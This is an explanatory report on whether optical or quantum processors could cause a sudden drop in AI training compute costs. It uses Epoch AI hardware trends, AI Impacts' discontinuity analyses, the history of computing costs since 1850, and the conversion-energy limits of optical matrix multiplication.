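# Could optical or quantum hardware cause a sudden drop in the cost of AI training compute?

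## What would count as a sudden drop in the cost of training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Computing hardware is the largest single expense in AI development. The price of each operation has fallen fairly steadily as chipmakers have improved their products, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that it will keep falling at about the same pace. Optical processors, which calculate with light, and quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum systems, could in principle make the price drop suddenly. Whether either could do so depends on physics and economics, but also on what counts as a sudden drop, because "the cost of compute" can refer to several quantities that change at different rates.

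### What a training run computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them or more. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer turns the list of numbers representing a token into a new list. A layer that takes in *n* numbers and puts out *m* has a grid, or matrix, of *m* × *n* weights. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products. Doing this for all the outputs is a matrix multiplication, which takes *m* × *n* multiply-accumulates (MACs), each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

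Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through all the layers and compares the network's prediction for each next token with the actual token. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. Then it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

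The number of operations follows almost directly from this. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a MAC is two FLOP. The forward pass uses each weight in one MAC per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size in each layer: one gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, and the other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the computer needs in order to continue to the layer before. That makes another 4 FLOP. The update takes only a few operations per weight and happens once per batch, which may hold millions of tokens, so estimates usually ignore it. The standard approximation is therefore

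C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. It leaves out some smaller work, such as the comparisons between tokens that language models make. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, it gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers run this arithmetic on specialised chips called accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). In its 2023 study of machine-learning hardware, the research institute Epoch AI listed a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) for one accelerator, Nvidia's H100. It put utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run uses, at between 20% and 70%. At 40%, the example above would take about 840,000 chip-hours, or three and a half days on 10,000 chips. Nearly all of that time goes to matrix multiplication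 and to moving the numbers for it, which is why alternative hardware is usually designed to do that multiplication.

An optical processor uses light to do part of a calculation, usually the matrix multiplication. In one common type of design, the brightness of a beam represents a number. The beam passes through an element that transmits a set fraction of the light, which multiplies the number by that fraction. When several beams fall on the same detector, their intensities add up. Many of these multiplications and additions can happen at once, in the time light takes to cross the device. The processor still needs converters to turn digital values into analog signals and back, and ordinary electronics to handle memory and most other steps. Optical interconnects are a separate technology that carries data between chips or racks as light and does no arithmetic.

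A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. A quantum algorithm manipulates that state so that measuring it is likely to give the right answer. For certain problems, the number of steps grows more slowly with problem size than it does for the best classical algorithm, which is called a quantum speedup. Physical qubits are noisy, so engineers use error correction to build one reliable logical qubit out of many physical ones. Each step of a quantum computation is slower and more expensive than a GPU's, so a quantum computer would have to save money by taking fewer steps.

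### Price, quantity and capability

The narrowest meaning of "the cost of compute" is the price of an operation. Analysts usually quote its inverse, price-performance, which is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. A cheap optical processor would show up in this measure, but a quantum computer would not, because its steps are not FLOP and counting them per dollar isn't useful.

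The total compute available at a given date depends on factories, power supplies and budgets as well as on price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Higher spending accounts for most of the difference. Supply can limit compute even when buyers have the money. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. A cheap new processor could still be scarce if it needed the same memory. A processor made in different factories from different parts could add to total compute even if it were no cheaper than a GPU.

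The cost of reaching a fixed capability also depends on algorithms. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute required to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for the price of hardware. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a fixed capability about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall in hardware prices equals only about 19 months of ordinary progress. A useful quantum speedup would lower the cost of a fixed capability in the same way as a better algorithm.

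These are all different from the cost of training the most capable model of the day, which is growing 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch's dashboard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the cost of running models on benchmarks. The price per unit of performance fell, but the cost of a full benchmark run stayed flat or went up, because the best results came from larger models that did more reasoning.

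### The current trend

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total computing performance of the chips sold, across 24 accelerator models, by the money spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. It measured performance as the peak operations per second on the specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by bits removes the gain from using less precise numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

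The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. A fit through twelve quarters that contain one big change of generation is weak evidence for a long-run rate, but a longer comparison on the same page gives it some support. Nvidia's GB300, which shipped in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

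Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower. Its 2023 study of 33 GPUs used in machine learning found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, or about 39% growth a year. Epoch AI gave a figure of 30% a year when it introduced its hardware database. Its November 2026 overview of AI chips still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. The 37% rate that is also in use falls within this range. Much of the gap may come from differences in method. The 2023 study covered a longer period, measured 32-bit arithmetic and weighted chips equally regardless of sales. Another Epoch AI calculation included each GPU's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server, while the new series counts only the accelerator. The rise to 49% is therefore weak evidence that hardware progress has sped up.

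A chip's price also differs from what it costs to make. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar of the chips bought at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's own high margin. Epoch also estimates that the components of four large designers' chips cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, while the quarterly spending in its price-performance data adds up to about $196 billion for the same year. The two datasets don't cover quite the same companies, but production seems to account for only about a quarter of what buyers pay. Competition could therefore cut prices severalfold without any new physics. The maker of a much cheaper processor could also keep most of the saving as profit, at least until a rival appeared.

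### How large a jump would have to be

The research group AI Impacts has studied sudden progress in many technologies, and its definition is usable here. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the new level arrived than the old trend implied. Between 10 and 100 years of progress on one occasion is a moderate discontinuity, and 100 years or more is a large one. The group calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

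AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. One takes the improvement since the last data point, works out how many years the old trend would have needed to produce it, and subtracts the years that actually went by. For a trend that grows by a factor *g* each year, an improvement by a factor *J* after *t* years has the size

ln(J) / ln(g) − t

in years. With *g* = 1.49 and no time elapsed, ten years of progress is 1.49¹⁰, or about 54-fold. A tenfold fall in price comes to 5.8 years and misses the threshold. If the new processor appeared two years after the last record, it would have to beat that record about 120-fold, because two years of ordinary progress were due anyway.

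The threshold for a sudden drop depends a lot on the assumed growth rate. AI Impacts uses the average growth between the first and last points of a trend rather than a line of best fit, and applying this method to Epoch's series gives about 40% a year.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Where the rate comes from | Ten years of progress | A tenfold jump equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | Epoch AI's hardware database at launch | 14-fold | 8.8 years |
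| 37% a year | Within the range of earlier estimates | 23-fold | 7.3 years |
| 40% a year | First and last quarters of the new series | 29-fold | 6.8 years |
| 49% a year | Best fit to the new series | 54-fold | 5.8 years |
| 66% a year | Top of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 159-fold | 4.5 years |

A tenfold jump is too small to count as a discontinuity in any row of the table, while a hundredfold jump counts in every row but the last. A large discontinuity is out of the question for this measure, since a century of progress at 49% a year would be an improvement of about 10¹⁷ times. The arrival of Blackwell chips affected the averages but came nowhere near a discontinuity. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which is 1.6 years of progress at that rate in one year.

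The drops discussed so far happen once, after which the price falls at the old rate from a lower level. A tenfold drop of this kind only brings later prices forward by about six years. If performance per dollar instead began to double every year, no single product would come close to AI Impacts' threshold, but after eight years hardware would be about ten times cheaper than on the old trend, and the gap would keep widening. Book production in Western Europe sped up in this way after the invention of the printing press, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43 by AI Impacts' estimate. Progress can also slow down when a gain uses up its own source. Chips sped up for years partly because developers found that AI models can work with less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have now shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch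 AI sees little or no room to go further. It therefore matters whether optical processors would keep improving as quickly as GPUs do.

A drop in cost below the threshold could still matter a great deal. The threshold is high because AI hardware already improves quickly. A single gain of 22% would count as a discontinuity in an industry where products improve by 2% a year, but a 90% cut in costs would not count in AI hardware, though it would transform companies' budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of those costs fell tenfold, the company could buy the same quantity for about $1 billion, or ten times as much for the same money. If only one company had the new hardware, its rivals would be about six years behind on price.

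### What a training run costs

The price of the accelerator is less than half of the price of training, although the calculation so far treats them as the same. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public breakdown, with estimates for models published up to the end of 2023. It charges each training run for the value that the chips lost during the run, rather than their full purchase price, because the chips remain useful afterwards. It assumes that chips lose value as newer ones offer more performance per dollar. For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, but the final training run accounted for only $40 million of hardware value and energy.

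The average shares for the final run are below. The last column, calculated from these shares, shows how much of the total cost would remain if only that item became ten times cheaper.

| Item | Share of the final run's cost | Total cost if this item fell tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | 60% of the original |
| Other server parts, including markup | 29% | 74% |
| Networking between servers | 17% | 85% |
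| Energy | 9% | 92% |

If an optical accelerator did the work of a GPU at a tenth of the price and with a tenth of the electricity, and nothing else changed, a training run would still cost a little over half as much as before. Even free chips and electricity would only roughly halve the cost. To make the whole run ten times cheaper, the new technology would have to reduce the cost of servers and networking by about the same proportion as the cost of chips. These estimates rely on approximate cost shares from Cottier and colleagues, who based the figure for server parts on only three comparisons between the price of a server and that of its GPUs, and assumed a constant share for networking. They also left out the data centre building and its staff.

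Researchers and engineers are also a large part of the cost of developing a model. The same study estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and failed attempts. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including their equity, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. If staff made up 29% of the cost, free computation would make development at most about 3.4 times cheaper.

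No equally detailed breakdown is public for the much larger training runs of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent figure is in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, which cites a January 2026 analysis showing that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of leading AI companies' total spending. That total includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, so the figure cannot replace the older breakdown, but it suggests that compute still accounts for somewhat more than half of spending.

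Lower power use is one of the main attractions of optical hardware, but it would cut the cost of the final training run by at most 9%. Electricity supply can also limit training. Cottier and colleagues warn that developers may struggle to secure enough power for larger clusters, whatever the price per kilowatt-hour. At a site where chips are waiting for a grid connection, hardware that used a tenth of the electricity per computation could allow up to ten times as much computation on the same supply, provided that the savings extended to memory, networking and cooling.

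## Has computing hardware ever become much cheaper in one jump?

Technology sometimes improves in sudden jumps, but mostly on measures that have little to do with the price of computing. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, and found that 20 of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. It counted 88 such jumps, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that AI Impacts judged robust. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

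The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate, which could be a constant amount or a constant percentage per year. In their example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Only 20 of the 88 jumps departed clearly enough from the earlier trend to count as robust.

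These counts don't show how likely a jump is in a typical technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed discontinuous. They started from around ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). About 32% of the trends contained a robust jump of more than a century's progress, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the group studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

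The number of jumps also depended heavily on the type of measure. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Those six had two jumps in total, each equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Price-performance is more like this second group. The few trends that measured cost directly also showed no clear large jump. The price of books fell steeply after the invention of printing, but the earlier data are too ambiguous to show that this was a jump. The cotton gin may have caused a moderate jump in the cost of cleaning cotton, and nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

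### Why optical fibre did not cause a jump

Telecommunications is the closest precedent for computing with light, because optical fibre replaced copper in a mature industry. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress in any of three measures. The first is the bandwidth-distance product (a link's data rate multiplied by the distance it can carry data at that rate) for all technologies from 1840 to 2015. The second is the same product for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000, and the third is the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. AI Impacts dates the first use of fibre in telecommunications to the 1970s and 1980s, so the first and third measures include the change from copper to fibre. According to a January 2023 note, the case study still contains errors, but they probably don't affect the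 finding of no large jump.

The result depends on measuring how much information a link can carry, rather than how quickly a short message arrives. The telegraph cable of 1858 sped up short transatlantic messages by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, since the alternative was a ship. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

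A simple model explains how a new physical medium can leave a trend smooth. Suppose that an old technology improves at a continuous rate *a* and a new one at a faster rate *b*. The new technology starts out worse, because its rival has had decades of refinement, and buyers switch when it draws level. At that moment the two are equally good, so the best available performance doesn't jump. It simply begins to grow at rate *b*. A jump requires something to keep the new technology out of use for a further *D* years. When it finally arrives, it is ahead by a factor of e^((*b* − *a*)*D*), which is worth

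(*b* − *a*) × *D* / *a*

years of progress at the old rate. If GPUs go on improving by 49% a year and a rival's price-performance doubles every year, the rival would have to be held back for about 13 and a half years to cause a ten-year jump.

Aircraft did face a barrier of this kind. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of its time, but it could not fly far enough to compete with them. By the time aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

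Nuclear explosives had a barrier too, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fissile material. Engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and gradually improve it. The physical advantage was also much larger, since fission releases vastly more energy per kilogram than a chemical reaction. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to twice the strength of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the group found only weak evidence on the cost of explosive power, and no clear improvement in it.

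### The cost of calculation since 1850

Computing has switched to a new physical technology several times, so its history is a more direct test. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of calculation from 1850 to 2006. He measured how many standard calculations each machine could do per second, using addition times for the early period and benchmark programs later, and compared this with the cost of owning and running the machine. Over the whole period, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

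The table below converts his estimates into growth in computing per dollar, for comparison with the 49% a year for recent AI chips.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% a year | Hand calculation, mechanical and relay machines |
| 1945–1955 | 57% a year | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 53% a year | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 44% a year | Transistors and integrated circuits |
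| 1975–1985 | 24% a year | Integrated circuits, including microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 110% a year | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 84% a year | Microprocessors |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly distinguishable from noise. The first coincided with the arrival of electronic computers, and Nordhaus estimates that the break most likely occurred in 1944. The second came more than ten years after the first microprocessor and did not involve a new physical medium.

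These growth rates can't show whether there was also a jump. The statistical method fits a series of straight lines (on a logarithmic scale) that have to meet at each break, so it turns any sudden drop into a steep slope. Finding a jump requires the costs of individual machines, which are in an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2001), *The Progress of Computing*. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), the price scale on that version's main graph seems to be wrong by around seven orders of magnitude. A mistake in the scale should not affect the ratios between machines, and the calculation below uses only those ratios.

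The cheapest calculator on the list from before the war, relative to its output, is the Millionaire, a mechanical machine of 1895. It cost about a tenth as much per calculation as the first machine on the list, from 1857, which makes an improvement of about 6.25% a year. ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, was 21.6 times cheaper per calculation than the Millionaire. By AI Impacts' method, the size of the jump in years is

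ln(21.6) / ln(1.0625) − 51 ≈ 0

because 51 years had gone by and the old trend would have delivered the same improvement in that time. But this old trend depends heavily on one unusually good calculator. With the 0.6% a year from the later study, ENIAC would be a jump of about 460 years. When progress has been close to zero, a small change in the estimated rate changes the answer enormously. Nordhaus also warns that estimates of early machines' performance can differ by a factor of three.

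The size of each step is more certain than the number of years of progress it equals. The list has two special-purpose vacuum-tube machines from the war, the Atanasoff–Berry Computer and the British codebreaking machine Colossus, followed by ENIAC and then, in 1949, by EDSAC at the University of Cambridge. The cheapest calculation on the list became about 170 times cheaper between the Millionaire and EDSAC, in four steps of 2.8, 4.5, 1.7 and 8 times. The last step is the largest on the list from 1940 to 2001. It equals decades of progress at the pre-war rate, but about five years at 49% a year.

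The cost of computing also kept falling quickly, by roughly another 14-fold from 1949 to 1955. That drop would have taken over 40 years at the faster estimate of the pre-war rate. The move to electronics therefore mainly made the cost fall faster. There may also have been a jump at the start, but the pre-war data are too poor to establish one.

Early computers built with transistors or microprocessors cost more per calculation than some older machines, and later ones overtook them. The first transistor computer in Nordhaus's list, the IBM 7090 of 1959, cost about 80% more per calculation than Whirlwind, a vacuum-tube machine listed under 1955. A year later the PDP-1, which also used transistors, was 2.8 times cheaper per calculation than Whirlwind. That improvement took five years from Whirlwind, but would have taken two at the pace of the previous decade. An early microprocessor machine,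 the Intellec-8 of 1973, was almost 70 times as expensive per calculation as the CDC 7600, a supercomputer from 1969. No microprocessor machine was the cheapest on the list until the Apple II in 1977. It was about four times cheaper than the previous record holder, equivalent to less than four years of progress at the average rate since ENIAC.

More recent data show a slowdown. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the series to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers. Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use. Once they could no longer do this, the time to complete a single task fell more slowly. Throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time, kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015, because chips had more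 and more cores working in parallel. The cost of computation continued to fall throughout.

### GPUs, specialised chips and shorter numbers

The move from CPUs to GPUs is the most relevant hardware change for AI so far. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford University reported in 2009 that a GPU trained certain neural networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU. In 2010, Intel engineers responded to claims of this kind by optimising 14 calculations for both types of chip, and found that the GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in finding a small GPU advantage, but the comparison shows that a poorly optimised baseline can account for much of an apparent jump. Both results also measure speed, not speed per dollar. Even a true 70-fold gain would have equalled only seven years of improvement at 84% a year, the rate Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006.

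Researchers were running neural networks on GPUs by 2004, but the approach became standard only after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two GPUs, won a major competition. AI Impacts found no jump in the error rate equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Hardware prices didn't drop suddenly either. AI Impacts estimated that between about 2011 and 2017, while GPUs were becoming the usual hardware for AI, the price of the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which was slower than in earlier decades.

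Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a better candidate for a jump. Google began using it in 2015, and its engineers reported two years later that it ran the company's neural networks about 15 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU and about 30 times as fast as a server CPU. The 15-fold gain over the GPU would equal about eight years of progress at the 39% a year in Epoch AI's 2023 study, or 12 to 19 years at the slower pace that AI Impacts measured for 2011 to 2017. But Google didn't publish what the chip cost, so its price-performance is unknown. The chip also only ran models that had already been trained, and Google did not sell it. Much of its advantage came from using 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia soon adopted. By 2017 Nvidia was claiming that its P40, released the year before, was twice as fast as the TPU at running trained models.

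Chips for mining Bitcoin came closest to a real jump in price-performance. Miners earn bitcoins by calculating one fixed function, called a hash, as many times as possible. In 2012 a good GPU cost about $500 and calculated around 650 million hashes per second. The first commercial mining machine with a specialised chip, the Avalon, reached customers in January 2013. It cost about $1,300 and calculated over 60 billion hashes per second, or 30 to 40 times as many per dollar. This put it nine to ten years ahead of a trend of 39% improvement a year. The new chips spread within months, and the total computing power of the Bitcoin network grew several-hundredfold during 2013.

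Mining suits a specialised chip unusually well, though. The function miners compute never changes, needs almost no memory, and can run on any number of chips that barely communicate. Training a neural network has none of these advantages. Mining was also only four years old in 2013, and miners had already gained about as much in 2010 by moving from CPUs to GPUs, so the 2013 jump was not unusual for mining's short history.

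Using less precise numbers has made chips much faster, but gradually. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained a fast 16-bit format in 2016, an 8-bit floating-point format in 2022 and a 4-bit one in 2024. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the move from 32 bits to 4 makes chips eight times faster. Over eight years, that is about 30% a year, so it helped to maintain the existing trend. The biggest single step was Nvidia's V100 in 2017, which combined 16-bit numbers with circuits designed for matrix multiplication. Its peak 16-bit speed was about six times that of the P100 from the year before. Even if the price had stayed the same, this would have equalled only four to five years of progress at the usual rate.

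### How far the past is a guide

This record is a reasonable starting point because it includes several cases in which a new technology took over from a mature rival, namely vacuum tubes, transistors, microprocessors and GPUs. None of them clearly produced a jump on the scale now required, which is about 54-fold at a growth rate of 49% a year. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to turn this into a probability. After no successes in *n* trials, it estimates the chance of success in the next one as 1 / (*n* + 2), which is one in six for four trials. The sample is too small to support a more precise estimate. It also leaves out technologies that never caught up with their rivals, such as the superconducting computer that IBM abandoned in 1983. One in six is therefore an estimate for a technology that does replace its rival, and the chance for an untested one should be lower.

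Few of AI Impacts' trends resemble the cost of computing. Four of its ten largest robust events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and others involve the size of ships, bridges and pyramids. A builder with enough money can make one enormous bridge, but a cheap processor has to be worth manufacturing in quantity. These differences are a good reason to ignore the overall figure of 32%, but they don't make a jump in computing costs more likely. The trends most like computing, such as telecommunications bandwidth, were among the smoothest in the collection.

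There is better evidence that jumps coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Computing in the 1940s followed much the same pattern. So if optical processors caused a sudden drop in price, it would be reasonable to expect faster progress afterwards, provided the new devices still had a lot of room to improve.

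The record is less useful for technologies that must cross a threshold before they are of any use. An optical processor could begin with a small market share and a small advantage, as the transistor did. A quantum computer is more like the transatlantic aeroplane, because it saves nothing until it is large and reliable enough to beat ordinary computers on a useful problem. It could improve for years before then without affecting the cost of computing.

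## How does an optical processor compute, and what limits its savings?

An electronic chip uses energy for every multiplication because its transistors switch. Light can do the same multiplication by passing through an optical element that needs little or no power. But the numbers start and finish in electronic memory, so an optical processor has to convert them into light and back, and the conversions usually take far more energy than the light does. The savings therefore depend mainly on how many multiplications the processor can do for each conversion.

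*The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) lists eleven features of light that could help a computer. McMahon thinks three matter most: light can carry signals over a far wider range of frequencies than a wire, many beams can run side by side, and the beams lose very little energy on the way. He expects a successful optical processor to need several of these features at once to compete with electronic chips, which have around 100 billion transistors working in parallel. The speed of light matters little, because he puts signals at about 40% of that speed in the silicon channels that guide light on a chip, and at about 20% in the wires of an electronic chip.

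### From digital numbers to light and back

Suppose a layer of a neural network multiplies a list of *N* inputs by an *N* × *N* matrix of weights. For each input, a digital-to-analog converter produces a proportional voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, which sets the brightness of a light beam. An input of 0.5 sets the beam to half its full brightness. The beam then passes through an element that transmits 60% of the light, which multiplies the input by a weight of 0.6 and leaves the beam at 0.3 of full brightness. A second beam, with an input of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25, comes out at 0.2. When both beams fall on the same detector, it produces a current proportional to 0.5, the sum of the two products.

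A real layer adds up thousands of such products for each output. This sum is called a dot product, and each detector produces one. An amplifier strengthens the detector's current, an analog-to-digital converter turns it back into a number, and ordinary electronics store the result or pass it on. Every input contributes to every output, so the processor has to make *N* copies of each beam, one for each output. A lens or a beam splitter can do this without extra electronics, whereas an electronic chip has to send the number along many wires.

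### The main designs

Optical processors differ mostly in how they represent the weights. An interferometer mesh represents them with a grid of light channels on a chip. At each junction, a Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits the light into two paths, delays one slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how the two waves combine, and so how much light leaves by each of the two exits. A mesh of lossless interferometers can only redistribute light, so a general matrix needs two meshes with a row of attenuators between them. Meshes are best suited to weights that rarely change, because calculating the delays for a new matrix is slow. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a CPU for a matrix of only 12 × 12.

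A microring weight bank gives each input its own wavelength of light. The wavelengths travel along one channel past a row of tiny rings, each of which removes light of a single wavelength. Tuning a ring changes how much light it removes, which sets the weight. A detector then adds up the light at all wavelengths. Rings take up less space than interferometers, but they represent numbers as brightness, which can't be negative. To handle negative numbers, the processor has to split the inputs and weights into positive and negative parts and multiply the parts separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes two to four times as much hardware and energy.

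Free-space systems send light through lenses and open air instead of channels on a chip. A display shows the inputs, and lenses project copies of it onto a spatial light modulator, a panel with millions of adjustable pixels. Each pixel holds one weight. In the laboratory, these systems have done about 500,000 multiplications in a single pass of light. Diffractive systems replace the adjustable panel with patterned layers that spread and recombine the light. These systems are compact and need almost no power, but the manufacturer usually fixes the weights when making the layers. A purely fixed pattern is useless for training, which changes the weights at every step.

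In a fourth design, the multiplication happens at the detector. Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, proposed to send both the inputs and the weights as pulses of light. An input pulse of amplitude *a* meets a weight pulse of amplitude *w* at a beam splitter, which produces one beam proportional to *a* + *w* and another proportional to *a* − *w*. A detector responds to the square of the amplitude, so the difference between two detectors' signals is

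(*a* + *w*)² / 2 − (*a* − *w*)² / 2 = 2*aw*

which is proportional to the product. The charge from successive pulses builds up in the detectors, and after *N* pulses it represents the whole dot product. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, so this design needs no splitting into parts, and the weights can change with every pulse. The drawback is that the processor must generate every weight as light each time it uses it, although it can share one weight beam among many inputs.

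### The energy of each multiplication

The energy argument for optical processors comes from counting conversions. If an *N* × *N* array processes a batch of *B* lists of inputs, such as one list for each token, it performs *N*²*B* MACs. It needs only *NB* input conversions, *NB* output conversions and *N*² weight loads. Dividing by the number of MACs gives

energy per MAC ≈ (*E*in + *E*out) / *N* + *E*weight / *B* + *E*light

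where *E*in and *E*out are the energies of one input and one output conversion, *E*weight is the energy of loading one weight, and *E*light is the light used per MAC. A larger array spreads each input and output conversion over more multiplications, and a larger batch does the same for each weight load. In a digital chip, by contrast, the energy of the arithmetic itself stays roughly constant per MAC.

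The table below assumes that each conversion and weight load uses 1 picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule, and leaves out the energy used by the light source. For comparison, Nvidia specifies a peak of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and a maximum power of about 1,000 watts for its B200 GPU. This works out to about 0.44 pJ per MAC, at two FLOP per MAC.

| Array size *N* | Batch *B* | Input and output | Weights | Total per MAC | Compared with the B200 at peak |
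|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.031 pJ | 1 pJ | 1.03 pJ | 2.3 times as much |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.031 pJ | 0.001 pJ | 0.032 pJ | 14 times less |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.0005 pJ | 1 pJ | 1.00 pJ | 2.3 times as much |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.0005 pJ | 0.001 pJ | 0.0015 pJ | 300 times less |

The last column compares a whole B200 with part of an optical processor. The B200's 1,000 watts also cover memory, control circuits and moving data across the chip, while the optical figures cover only conversions and weight loads. But the two rows with a batch of one are unfair to the optical processor, because a GPU also falls far short of its peak speed when it has to fetch every weight for a single use.

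*N* in this formula is the size of the optical array, not of the model. A 64 × 64 array would have to process GPT-3's layers, which are 12,288 numbers wide, in small blocks. It would have to convert each input again for every block that used it and convert each block's partial results separately, so the savings would still be those for *N* = 64.

One picojoule per conversion is also optimistic for the fastest designs. In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) used published component figures for a system running at 10 billion cycles per second. They assumed 10 pJ for a 5-bit input conversion, 3.17 pJ for a 7-bit output conversion and 2.4 pJ for amplifying the signal. Reading an 8-bit input from on-chip memory and writing an output back would take another 2.4 pJ each. One input and one output together would therefore use about 20 pJ, or 0.32 pJ per MAC for a 64 × 64 array,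 which is nearly as much as the B200 uses in total per MAC.

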